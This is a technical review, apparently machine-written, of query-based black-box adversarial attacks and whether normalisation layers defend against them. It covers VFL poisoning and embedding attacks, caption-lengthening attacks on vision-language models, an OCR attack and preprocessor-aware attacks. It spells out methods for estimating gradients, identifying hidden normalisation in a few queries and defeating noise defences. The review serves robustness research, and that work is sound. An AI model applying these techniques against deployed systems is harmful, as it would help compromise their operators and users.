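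| Spread of the vector before the probe | Movement of the coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 0 (all zeros) | 2.35 |
| 0.01 | about 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.00009 |

The first row comes from raising one of the 16 zeros to 0.01. The mean becomes 0.000625, so the raised coordinate is 0.009375 above it. The variance is 0.00000586, and adding ε and taking the square root gives a divisor of 0.00398. The normalised coordinate is therefore 2.35, and lowering the zero by 0.01 instead gives −2.35.

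No coordinate in a normalised list of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.87, so each query moves the coordinate about 60% of the way to an extreme. The attacker is therefore comparing two opposite embeddings rather than two neighbouring ones. With the smaller ε of 0.000001 that Trochelmann and colleagues use in their training runs, the coordinate would move by 3.58.

If the rest of the network were linear, such a comparison would still give a slope with the correct sign and 79% of the correct size. A real network is nonlinear between the two points being compared, so the sign could be wrong. A probe of 0.0001 would fix this because it moves the normalised coordinate by only 0.03.

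The size of the next step is a bigger problem. Suppose that network is linear and the correct slope at zero is 32, so the attacker measures about 25. The attack subtracts the whole slope from the coordinate, moving it from 0 to −25 in one step. The spread of the vector is now about 6, so later slopes are about a sixth as large as they would be at a spread of 1. Even if the attack scales those slopes up to 0.1, 300 iterations can move each of the other coordinates by only about 1.9, so the first randomly chosen coordinate would largely determine the direction of the embedding. The attack would then fail because the step was too large, and dividing the vector by its spread would solve the problem.

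A random vector with a spread of 1 causes none of these problems, so the finite difference is a sound estimate of the gradient. The probe moves the normalised coordinate by about 0.009, and the layer's curvature changes the measured slope by only a few parts in a million. The curvature of the rest of the network adds some error, as it would without normalisation.

Qiu and colleagues tested normalisation with poisoning, where the attack starts from the random noise pattern r instead of zero. They don't give the spread of r, so the third row of the table is an assumption about their experiment. The probe would be too large only if the spread were close to 0.01 or below. Noise that faint would have been an odd choice, because the top model was supposed to learn to recognise r. So the test in which the defence worked probably didn't include the case where layer normalisation most clearly upsets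 the estimates.

### When the estimates do fail

Finite differences can fail with or without normalisation, for example when there are too few queries for the number of dimensions. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a different setting in *ZOTTA*, where they adjusted a trained image classifier to noisy or blurred photographs while it was in use. They estimated the gradient over the gains and offsets of all the model's normalisation layers, about 38,000 parameters, and compared it with the exact gradient from backpropagation.

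The estimated gradient stayed nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). The estimate's length also fluctuated far more than the true gradient's.

The number of dimensions is enough to explain such a result. With five random directions, the default in *ZOTTA*, the error formula for random-direction estimates gives a cosine similarity of about 0.011 in 38,000 dimensions, whatever kind of layer the parameters belong to. The estimates were still useful, as average accuracy rose from 55.5% to 63.7% when Zhang and colleagues updated all the normalisation layers using a loss designed to give steadier estimates. Updating only three of the twelve layers raised it to 66.6%, or to 61.7% with a single random direction per update.

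These gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, not its inputs, so they don't measure how well a black-box attack would work. But they show that finite differences can guide a search in a model that uses layer normalisation throughout, even when each estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The VFL attacker's problem is far easier because there are only 16 coordinates, which the attacker can measure one at a time.

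Rounding is a more plausible cause of failure in VFL. The two answers differ by about 2h times the slope. If the server reports probabilities to four decimal places and h is 0.01, the attacker can't reliably detect slopes below about 0.005. Normalisation can push a slope below that limit by dividing it by a large σ, although a larger h would make it detectable again.

Many normalisation layers in a row can shrink the gradient much further. Trochelmann and colleagues prove that each layer multiplies the gradient by at most the largest learned gain divided by σ. If 24 layers each halved the gradient, and nothing else in the network compensated, less than one ten-millionth would be left. Trochelmann and colleagues see this shrinkage as a problem for training, and add a penalty that discourages the variance from rising above 1. In Qiu and colleagues' defence, the attacker's embedding passes through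 only one added normalisation step.

Coarse arithmetic doesn't necessarily stop finite differences from working either. Zhang and colleagues also tested an 8-bit version of their classifier, which stores numbers so coarsely that backpropagation no longer works on it. Their zeroth-order method raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 64.8%. The probes were large enough to change the output despite the rounding. Noise in the answers raises different problems because the same query then gives different results.

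Saturation can also erase the difference. A model that is almost certain of its answer returns probabilities very close to 0 and 1, which hardly move when the input changes. Suppose there are two classes and the target's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is 20 below the other's. The target's probability is then about 0.000000002. A probe that narrows the gap by 0.01 changes Qiu and colleagues' loss by about 0.00000000004. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so both queries give the same loss and the estimated slope is exactly zero.

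Taking logarithms, as AutoZOOM does, solves this problem if the server returns unrounded probabilities. The logarithm of the target's probability rises from −20.00 to −19.99, which the attacker can easily see. But Qiu and colleagues use the raw probabilities in their loss, and their attack deliberately works on samples that the model puts in the source class with high confidence, where the probabilities are flattest. If estimates did fail in the normalisation test, these flat probabilities are a likely cause, and a different loss might have fixed the problem.

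### A cap on the attacker's influence

The alternative explanation is that even the best embedding would not be good enough, because layer normalisation fixes its length at about 4 before any learned gain is applied.

Consider one of the 64 hidden units in the top model. It receives a weighted sum of the two parties' embeddings,

w·a + u·b + constant

where a is the attacker's normalised embedding, b is the honest party's, and w and u are the weights that the unit gives to them. The attacker's term can't exceed 4 times the length of w, even if the attacker knows every gradient.

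Normalisation also caps the honest party's term, at 4 times the length of u. The weights then mainly determine which party can outweigh the other, and they usually favour the party with more features. This is consistent with the VFL results.

A cap can also produce success rates between 0 and 100%, because the attacker uses one prepared embedding for every sample in the source class, and the honest party's evidence is stronger for some samples than for others. For example, suppose the honest party contributes −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 to the evidence for approving five loan applicants. If the attacker can contribute at most 2.5, it gets the first two approved, a success rate of 40%. With a maximum of 0.5 it gets none approved, and with no maximum it can get all five approved.

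The cap matters only if the attack on the undefended model used longer embeddings, which it could have done. If it scales every slope up to 0.1 and always moves each coordinate in the same direction, 300 iterations change each of the 16 coordinates by about 1.9, which adds up to a vector of length 7.5. Slopes already above 0.1 would make the vector longer. Qiu and colleagues don't report the length of the embeddings that succeeded, so we don't know how much of this range the attack used.

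They do come close to this explanation elsewhere in the paper. To justify poisoning, they write that the top model may give a small weight to the embedding of an attacker with few features, so it may be hard to change the prediction however well the attacker optimises that embedding. That argument concerns a model without normalisation, in which the attacker can at least make up for a small weight with a longer embedding, an option that normalisation removes.

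A cap also accounts for the drop in the scale attack's success rate, but the replay attack is harder to explain because it sends a genuine embedding that was not deliberately lengthened. It does use samples that the model classifies with high confidence, and these may tend to have longer embeddings, an advantage that normalisation would remove. Normalisation might also have weakened the poisoning by limiting how strongly the pattern r could stand out during training. All the attacks in the test relied on poisoning, so this could have lowered every success rate.

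A serious objection to the cap explanation is that the top model trains with the normalisation in place, so it can learn larger weights to make up for the shorter embeddings. Any learned gain in the normalisation layer would also raise the limit. A fixed embedding length therefore guarantees a limit, but that limit may be high. Whether it was low enough to stop the attack depends on weights that Qiu and colleagues don't report.

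### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different results in experiments that a researcher with a copy of the model could run:

| Experiment | If gradient estimates failed | If normalisation capped the attacker's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the normalised model with exact gradients | The attack succeeds | The attack still fails |
| Improve the estimates with a better h, logarithms or more decimal places | The success rate rises | The success rate hardly changes |
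| Replace normalisation with a length limit that leaves shorter embeddings unchanged | The attack recovers | The attack stays weak |
| Take successful embeddings from the undefended model and shorten them to an ordinary length | Most still succeed | Most fail |

In the third experiment, the researcher would retrain the model with the length limit in place. An embedding below the limit passes through unchanged, so the limit can't distort the slopes that the attacker measures there. But it does prevent the attacker from succeeding just by making an embedding very long. The fourth experiment uses only the embeddings that Qiu and colleagues had already generated, so it needs no retraining or new attack.

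The cap is the more likely explanation on present evidence. Layer normalisation leaves the slopes easy to measure from a random start of ordinary spread, and the replay and scale attacks weakened even though they measure no slopes. Poor slope estimates may still have contributed. If the cap keeps the attacker from moving a confident model far from its original answer, the probabilities stay in the range where rounding hides the small differences the estimates depend on. Logarithms or exact gradients would fix the estimates, but the attack would succeed only if some embedding within the cap could change the prediction.

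## What have other experiments shown about normalisation and query-based attacks?

Normalisation layers don't stop attackers from estimating gradients. Zeroth-order attacks work against modern image classifiers and language models, nearly all of which contain such layers. For example, AutoZOOM fooled Inception-v3, which applies batch normalisation after its convolutional layers, on all 50 pictures.

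A successful attack on a normalised network doesn't show what effect the normalisation had, since the attack might have been easier without it. Researchers have to train the same network with and without normalisation to find out.

### The same network with and without batch normalisation

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation using white-box attacks. Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 20 small steps along the exact gradient and trims the perturbation back to the allowed size after each step. They trained most of the networks themselves but downloaded matching pairs for ImageNet.

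The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Images and network | Ordinary images, without → with batch normalisation | Attacked images, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), VGG8 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6 → 95.9 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 (right answer among the top five) | 90.4 → 91.5 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
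| MNIST, small fully connected network | 97.95 → 97.88 | 66.7 → 22.9 |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in every pair. On MNIST, under a 100-step attack closely related to PGD, normalising a single layer lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points.

Galloway and colleagues summarise the effect as a double-digit loss of robustness on five datasets, but some of the losses they report are smaller. The WideResNet lost about 5 points, perhaps because the version meant to have no batch normalisation still had one such layer. On ImageNet, the loss was 8.5 to 11 points in top-five accuracy and 2.4 to 4.2 points in top-one accuracy.

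The attacks were also weaker than their limit of 0.03 suggests. Galloway and colleagues applied that limit to standardised pixels, which they allowed to range from −2 to 2 on CIFAR-10, so it was about 2/255 of the full range. The comparison within each pair of networks is fair because both faced the same limit, but these percentages are not comparable with results for a limit of 8/255.

Adding random noise requires no gradient, yet it reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 76.6% with batch normalisation and only to 93.0% without it. This counts against the objection that networks without batch normalisation only looked more robust because their gradients were less useful to the attacker. On ImageNet, however, batch normalisation sometimes helped against noise, raising VGG-16's accuracy from 60.7% to 65.4%.

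Because of this mismatch, Galloway and colleagues ran a second check on ImageNet. They made perturbations on VGG-11 with and without batch normalisation, then tested them on other networks. Perturbations from the unnormalised version did 10.5 to 16.4 points more damage to normalised networks than perturbations from the normalised version did to unnormalised ones. Galloway and colleagues interpreted this as confirmation of the white-box result.

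But that comparison changes the source of the perturbations as well as the target. With the unnormalised VGG-11 as the source, VGG-13 classified 37.8% of the images correctly without batch normalisation and 42.9% with it, so the normalised network did slightly better. With the normalised VGG-11 as the source, the figures were 58.2% and 45.0%, so the unnormalised network did better. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which network makes stronger perturbations than of which one resists them.

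Another result from the same experiment is better evidence against the objection. With larger steps, the exact-gradient attack cut VGG-11's accuracy to 1.2% without batch normalisation and 0.3% with it, which it could not have done if the gradients were useless.

Training choices also affect robustness. Engineers often train batch-normalised networks with higher learning rates and less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Galloway and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times higher for the normalised networks, but these were still less accurate under attack than the unnormalised ones (40.6% against 55.6% for VGG8). Weight decay had a larger effect. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, it raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation, and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. A normalised network with weight decay beat an unnormalised one without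 it, but batch normalisation still lowered accuracy when everything else was equal.

Benz and colleagues later reported the same harm, in work on perturbations that transfer between networks.

None of these attackers had to estimate a gradient, so the results show how easily a small change can fool the network, but not how easily an attacker can find that change through queries. Little more reasoning is needed to connect the two for batch normalisation, because it applies a fixed rescaling in inference mode, which can't hide the gradient. Galloway and colleagues also connect their findings with earlier theory that stacked batch normalisation layers make the gradients of an untrained network grow exponentially with depth. If anything, larger gradients would make the differences between a model's outputs easier for an attacker to detect.

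Layer normalisation might behave differently, and Galloway and colleagues didn't test it.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, are a good place to look for problems with layer normalisation because they contain dozens of such layers. In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked seven of these models with the NES estimator. They tried to make the captions longer rather than wrong. The models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a longer caption takes more time and electricity.

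The attacker sees the caption and the token probabilities, so this is a score-based attack. Its objective is the sum of the caption's length, a term that rises as the model becomes less likely to stop writing, and a term that rises as the model becomes less certain about the next word. The attack uses five random directions per step and two queries per direction, so its 500 steps take 5,000 queries, not counting any extra queries to check progress.

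Wang and colleagues don't discuss normalisation, but the designs of the models they attacked are public. The first four use layer normalisation in both their image encoders and their text generators. The other three generate text with language models that use RMS normalisation.

| Model | Normalisation in the text generator | Average increase in caption length |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (an open version) | Layer | 128% |
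| BLIP | Layer | 72% |
| GIT | Layer | 76% |
| Florence-2 | Layer | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RMS | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | RMS | 61% |
| MiniGPT-4 | RMS | 47% |

These figures are for 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard captioning dataset. Results on ImageNet photographs were similar.

Random damage to the image doesn't explain the longer captions. On Flamingo, Gaussian noise shortened captions by 4%, even though it changed the images almost four times as much as the attack did. Noise and heavy JPEG compression lengthened captions on some models, by up to 29% on BLIP, but always by much less than the attack did.

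The gradient estimates must have been very poor. Flamingo's input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. For five random directions, the error formula gives a cosine similarity of about 0.006 between the estimated and true gradients, or an angle of about 89.7 degrees. The attack still worked, as such attacks do on ordinary classifiers.

The attack worked even when the attacker used only the length of the caption, which increased by 64% on Flamingo. Length is a whole number, so most tiny changes to the image don't affect it, and its true gradient is almost always zero. Wang and colleagues got around this by probing far from the image. With their settings, a typical probe lies about 39 units away, while the finished perturbation is only about 10 units long.

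They also ran two white-box attacks on the same models. The stronger of the two on Flamingo, Verbose Images, lengthened captions by 122%, slightly less than the zeroth-order attack. On BLIP it lengthened them by 125%, against 72% for the zeroth-order attack, and on Florence-2 by 20%, against 52%. If normalisation had ruined the gradient estimates, we would expect the attacks with exact gradients to do much better on every model. But the white-box attacks used different objectives, ran for only 50 steps and made smaller changes to the image, so this comparison doesn't measure exactly how much estimating the gradients weakened the zeroth-order attack.

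Each transformer block has a skip connection, which adds the block's unnormalised input to its output, so a probe could affect the answer while bypassing the normalisation inside the blocks. However, the CLIP image encoder inside Flamingo also normalises its activations once before the first block, and every change to the image must pass through that layer.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that layer or RMS normalisation generally stops gradient estimation, but they don't count against the other explanation for the VFL results. An attacker who controls the whole image doesn't have to outweigh an honest party, so capping the length of activations won't necessarily limit what the attacker can achieve.

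### A failed attack on a document reader

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had much less success attacking DeepSeek-OCR in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. This model converts pictures of documents into text, using layer normalisation in its image encoder and RMS normalisation in its text generator. The attacker sees only the final text, with no probabilities.

Sun and colleagues score that text by its similarity to what the model produced for the clean page. The score is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they diverge. The attack estimates how the score changes along four random directions per step and tries to lower it to 0.05. None of the nine pages in their pilot reached that level. Attempts to make the model write a particular phrase also failed.

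This result should not be credited to normalisation. The attack made at most 181 queries per page, compared with about 5,000 per photograph in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and it had less information. Every image also went through 8-bit rounding and JPEG compression before the model read it, which Sun and colleagues warn can erase the difference between two probes. Attacks on models with the same kinds of normalisation succeeded when the attacker had probabilities and more queries.

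Sun and colleagues' strongest result came from a demonstration page that they left out of the count. The model started repeating itself, its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, and the similarity fell to 0.057, just short of success. They draw no general conclusion from this page, and they had not yet measured how much the output varies between repeated runs on the same clean page.

### Later attacks on vertical federated learning

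Images differ from the short embeddings in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, so attacks on other VFL systems are a closer comparison. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used NES on embeddings. The attacker is an outsider who can intercept and alter messages between some of the parties and the server, but doesn't know the models or have any test data in advance.

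The attacker must choose which parties' messages to alter, and some choices work much better than others. Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a gambling problem, in which the attacker tries different combinations, tracks how often each succeeds, and concentrates on the promising ones. For each sample, the attacker then makes up to 2,000 queries to improve the altered embeddings. When the attacker wanted a particular answer, the attack succeeded on 38% to 99% of samples across six datasets of tables, images and text.

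Yao and colleagues didn't try normalisation as a defence, but their results are relevant to why it worked for Qiu and colleagues. By default, Yao and colleagues let the attacker change each number in an embedding by at most 30% of the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in the embeddings under attack. Raising this limit made almost no difference on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

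This weakens the cap as an explanation. If an attacker can do well while staying close to an ordinary embedding, it doesn't need very long ones, so forbidding them through normalisation wouldn't hinder it much. Layer normalisation would even let the attacker send an embedding pointing in almost any direction, which the 30% limit doesn't allow.

However, Yao and colleagues tune a new perturbation for every sample, whereas Qiu and colleagues' attack reuses one embedding for the whole source class. That embedding has to outweigh even the strongest genuine evidence, so extra length would help it much more than it would help a perturbation tuned to one sample. An obvious next experiment is to attack the normalised model one sample at a time. If the success rate recovers, normalisation mainly protects against an attacker who can't adapt to the individual customer.

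Yao and colleagues tested a defence that, like normalisation, sits in front of the top model. It is an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce clean embeddings, and it pulls unusual embeddings back towards ordinary ones. When the attacker wanted any wrong answer and could change each number by at most 10% of the range, the autoencoder lowered the success rate by 35% to 72%, while randomised smoothing and dropout barely reduced it. So a step in front of the top model can weaken an NES attack considerably, although the autoencoder removes far more than the mean and scale that normalisation removes.

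An attacker who takes part in training can avoid estimating gradients. In *HASSLE*, the attacker replaces the real embeddings of samples from the target class with an invented one. The party that runs the top model then returns the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, as in ordinary VFL training, and the attacker uses it to improve the embedding each round. With two parties, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on four datasets and 85% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

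Normalisation on the server wouldn't hide this gradient. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the normalisation layer to the attacker's embedding, so it already includes the layer's effect. The finance company in the earlier example could therefore collect exact gradients throughout training, before making any zeroth-order queries.

### When a step in front of the model does waste queries

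A fixed, harmless-looking transformation can severely weaken a query-based attack, and one way this happens is well documented. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) studied the steps that real services apply to a picture before classifying it, such as cropping, resizing and compression. Earlier researchers had mostly tested attacks on the classifier alone.

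The attacker sees only the predicted label, but two of the four attacks tested, HopSkipJump and QEBA, still estimate gradients. Both start from an image on the boundary between two labels, move it slightly in many random directions, and record the label after each move. They then average the directions, with a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other, to get a rough estimate of the gradient.

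The target was ResNet-18, a classifier that itself contains batch normalisation, and the attacker had 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how far the attack had to move each picture to change its label. A smaller distance means a stronger attack. These are the averages for HopSkipJump when any wrong label would do:

| Step before the classifier | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker allows for it |
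|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | (not needed) |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |

A bilinear resize made the attack about seven times worse. Someone who tested only the standard attack could easily have announced a new defence.

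The nearest-pixel resize shows most clearly what went wrong. It keeps only 224 × 224 of the 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about one in 21. The attacker doesn't know which pixels survive, so it spreads its changes over all of them. If the squared length of the perturbation is spread evenly, only about 1/21 of it reaches the classifier, so the whole perturbation must be about 4.6 (√21) times as long to have the same effect. The measured ratio, 16.5/3.6, is also about 4.6. The other attacks in the study gave ratios between 4.3 and 4.8.

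Cropping fits the same calculation. Removing a border that contains 23% of the pixels should lengthen the perturbation by 14%, and Sitawarin and colleagues measured increases of 8% to 16%.

When QEBA was run for longer, its results levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the preprocessor never caught up with the one that allowed for it. A longer run is also an obvious suggestion for the VFL experiment. If that run still fails, the attack could be wasting queries in the same way.

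### How the attacker finds and avoids the preprocessor

To allow for the preprocessor, the attacker first has to identify it, using labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

1. Take two images with different labels and repeatedly narrow the difference between them, until they differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
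2. Guess a preprocessor, for example a bilinear resize to 224 pixels.
3. Change both images in ways that this preprocessor would discard, and query the service again.
4. If both labels stay the same over repeated trials, accept the guess. After a wrong guess, the changes reach the classifier, and because the pair lies right on the boundary, at least one label will probably flip.

On models hosted on Hugging Face, a public model library, identifying a common type of resize took about 49 queries on average, and finding an arbitrary resize took 632. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of pictures.

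When a system crops or resizes images before classifying them, the attacker shrinks its picture to the size the classifier uses and runs the ordinary attack on the small version, so no queries are wasted. It then calculates the smallest change to the large picture that will produce the successful small one.

This brought the distance back to 3.6 for cropping and 3.7 for the nearest-pixel resize. With the bilinear resize it remained at 6.0, so the abstract's claim that the attacks recover the same efficacy is too strong. Some of the remaining gap comes from the resize itself. If each small pixel is the plain average of four large ones, even an attacker who knows this has to raise all four by 0.1 to raise the small pixel by 0.1, which is twice the distance of raising one pixel by 0.1.

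JPEG compression and colour rounding need a different method because their outputs come in discrete steps. The attacker works out what each probe will look like after preprocessing and uses the resulting direction when averaging. For JPEG at a quality setting of 60, this reduced HopSkipJump's distance from 9.2 to 1.5.

The same method worked on DeiT III, a vision transformer that uses layer normalisation throughout. When images were JPEG-compressed before reaching the model, QEBA's average distance for a chosen wrong label fell from 95.9 to 48.1 once the attacker accounted for the compression. The attack estimated gradients from labels alone, and its main obstacle was a preprocessor outside the network.

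### Is layer normalisation that kind of step?

Layer normalisation also discards information, so an attacker who doesn't account for it could waste effort in the same way. But it discards only two directions, however many activations it receives, whereas the nearest-pixel resize discards about 95% of the directions in which the attacker can change a picture.

The calculation that worked for cropping and resizing gives a rough estimate of how much longer normalisation makes the perturbation. If an attack spreads its changes evenly over 16 activations and the layer ignores two directions, the perturbation has to be √(16/14) times as long, or about 7% longer. With 1,024 activations, it has to be 0.1% longer. Neither increase could reduce an 85% success rate to zero, especially in VFL, where the attacker isn't penalised for a longer perturbation.

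An attacker could still copy Sitawarin and colleagues' way of avoiding a preprocessor. Their method requires that applying the preprocessor twice gives the same result as applying it once, and that its outputs vary continuously. Layer normalisation meets both conditions if we set aside ε and the learned gain and offset, which are fixed and can count as part of the next layer. An embedding that already has a mean of zero and a spread of one passes through unchanged, so the VFL attacker can restrict its search to such embeddings. It doesn't need to convert the result back, because it can send the server any embedding.

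Identifying the normalisation would take fewer queries than identifying a resize. The attacker picks a customer the model is unsure about and sends their embedding, then the same embedding doubled. If the probabilities don't change, the system almost certainly removes the embedding's scale. With a third query, which adds a constant to all 16 numbers, the attacker can distinguish layer normalisation, which removes the shift, from L2 and RMS normalisation, which don't. Nobody has reported trying this on Qiu and colleagues' system, but it follows directly from the formulas.

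Layer normalisation differs from nearest-pixel resizing in which inputs can still reach the model. Every small picture that fools the undefended classifier can be produced by resizing some larger picture, so an attacker who understands the resize can fully restore the attack's effectiveness. Layer normalisation, however, caps the embedding's length. If the embeddings that fooled the undefended top model were longer than the cap, an attacker who knows about the layer still can't get them through it.

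## What changes if the normalisation is random or depends on other inputs?

Every layer considered so far, except batch normalisation in training mode, gives the same output for the same input. An attacker therefore learns nothing new by repeating a query, and any difference between two answers comes from the difference between the two inputs. If a layer instead draws random numbers, or computes its mean and spread from other people's inputs, each answer contains its own error. The attacker estimates a slope by dividing the difference between two answers by the small distance between the inputs, which magnifies that error.

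Qiu and colleagues' defence was probably layer normalisation, which involves no randomness, so noise is unlikely to explain their result. But noise can hinder zeroth-order attacks, and several groups have designed defences that use it.

### How noise spoils a slope

Suppose each answer is f plus an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. With errors n₁ and n₂ in the two answers, the symmetric formula gives

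( f(x + heᵢ) + n₁ − f(x − heᵢ) − n₂ ) / 2h = gᵢ + (n₁ − n₂) / 2h

where gᵢ is the estimate without noise. The variances of independent errors add, so n₁ − n₂ has a standard deviation of √2·s. Dividing by 2h gives the noise in the slope:

√2·s / 2h = s / (√2·h)

If s and h are both 0.01, the noise is about 0.71. That is seven times a true slope of 0.1, so with Gaussian errors a single measurement has the right sign only about 56% of the time. Averaging n measurements divides the noise by √n, so 50 measurements, or 100 queries, reduce it to 0.1 and give the right sign about 84% of the time. Measuring all 16 coordinates of a VFL embedding this way takes 1,600 queries instead of 32.

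A larger probe step is often cheaper than averaging. Multiplying h by 10 divides the noise by 10 and the number of repeats by 100. But it also increases the error from the curvature of f, which is about (h²/6)·f‴. In the earlier example, f = x₁³ + 4x₁x₂, the third derivative along x₁ is 6, so this error is exactly h²:

| Probe step h | Noise when s = 0.01 | Curvature error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0001 |
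| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.01 |
| 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.0071 | 1 |

The best step size here is about 0.17. The true slope at (1, 2) is 11, so both errors are negligible. A real attacker doesn't know the third derivative but can try several step sizes and keep the one that works best.

A defender might try to stop the attacker from averaging repeated queries by fixing the noise for each input, so that the same query always returns the same result. But the attacker can instead average over slightly different queries, for example by varying h a little or changing an unimportant pixel. If the defender prevents this by giving nearby inputs the same noise, n₁ equals n₂ and the noise cancels in the subtraction.

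### When other inputs set the scale

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) suspected in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that batch normalisation's stored averages make networks vulnerable, because the averages come from ordinary images and adversarial images shift the activations. To test this, they classified attacked images in batches of 128, normalising each batch with its own mean and variance, without retraining the network.

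The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with PGD as the attack.

| Images and network | Ordinary images, stored → batch statistics | Attacked images, stored → batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-20 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 7.7 → 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.1 → 87.2 | 23.1 → 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.6 → 91.4 | 53.7 → 57.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 4.4 → 19.0 |

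With Awais and colleagues' method, the attack still cut ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost in half, and VGG-16 gained only four points. They write in their abstract that the vulnerability of batch normalisation "disappears", which is true on CIFAR-10 in a narrow sense, because a network without any normalisation scored only 29.0% under the same attack. The method also needs large batches. With small ones, accuracy on ordinary images falls towards zero, so a service that classifies one picture at a time couldn't use it.

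These were white-box attacks, and Awais and colleagues don't say whether the attacker computed gradients with stored or batch statistics. If it used stored statistics, its gradients were for a slightly different function from the one they tested, which would make the defence look better than it is.

For an attacker who can only query the network, other users' inputs in the batch act as noise. In a fully connected layer, the mean of 128 unrelated activations varies from batch to batch by about 0.09 of their standard deviation (1/√128). If a probe moves the attacker's own activation by 0.01 standard deviations, about a ninth as much, the formula above gives about 39 repeated measurements to reduce the noise from this one activation to the size of the slope. If the attacker can get both probes into the same batch, they share a mean and a spread, and most of the noise cancels.

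An attacker who fills the whole batch can remove the noise by sending the same companion inputs every time. They can also choose companions that change the network's answer. In the earlier example, an activation of 5 became 0.45 alongside 1, 3 and 7, but −1.73 alongside three 9s. The attacker can therefore change how the network processes an input without changing the input itself. Using stored averages would prevent this. Awais and colleagues didn't test such an attacker and leave the effects of this dependence on the batch to future work.

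RobustNorm, a replacement for batch normalisation, subtracts the mean and divides by a power of the range. On CIFAR-10 it raised ResNet-38's accuracy under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3%, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, only from 12.7% to 29.2%. The two attacks limit the perturbation differently, but the large difference between these gains suggests that PGD may have failed partly because its gradients were less useful.

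### Picking a normalisation layer at random

Random normalisation aggregation chooses the type of normalisation layer at random. Dong, Chen and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*. In their CIFAR-10 networks, each normalisation step has a batch version and an instance version, which uses the mean and variance of each channel within a single image. Each time the network classifies an image, it picks one version at random at every step. ResNet-18 has 20 normalisation steps, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths through the network.

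The attacker knows all the parameters but not which path the network will take. The attacker computes a perturbation for one random path, and the network then classifies the image along another. Dong and colleagues also use perturbations computed for one path to train a different one.

With a limit of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored as follows:

| Normalisation | Ordinary images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
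|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Layer | 79.8% | 45.4% | 41.5% |
| Instance | 77.1% | 42.8% | 38.3% |
| Random choice of batch or instance | 84.3% | 60.7% | 65.6% |

Randomness did not reduce accuracy here, although all four networks had adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Layer normalisation did worse than batch normalisation under both attacks, so it provided no special protection.

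The AutoAttack results are a reason to be cautious about the random network's apparent robustness. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is normally a harder test than PGD, as it was for the three fixed layers. It did less damage than PGD to the random network, so the randomness probably disrupted the attack. The results are even more lopsided for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Accuracy was 0.4% with batch normalisation and 76.7% with the random choice. A change that only just crosses the boundary on one path may easily fall short on another, but an attacker could respond by making the change slightly larger.

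The standard way to attack a randomised network is to average gradients over many random paths and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Dong and colleagues describe EOT in their review of earlier work, but their main experiments don't include it. It would plausibly help the attacker, because many perturbations already work on paths the attacker didn't use. When the attack path and the classification path differed at 10 of the 20 steps, accuracy under PGD was still only about 61%, against 84% on ordinary images.

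They didn't try a zeroth-order attack either. A score-based attacker could average the scores from repeated queries to get the slope of the average network over all paths.

### Adding noise to every input

Random noise defence is simpler, since it takes one line of code to add fresh Gaussian noise to each input before the model normalises it. *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports how well the defence works at different probe steps.

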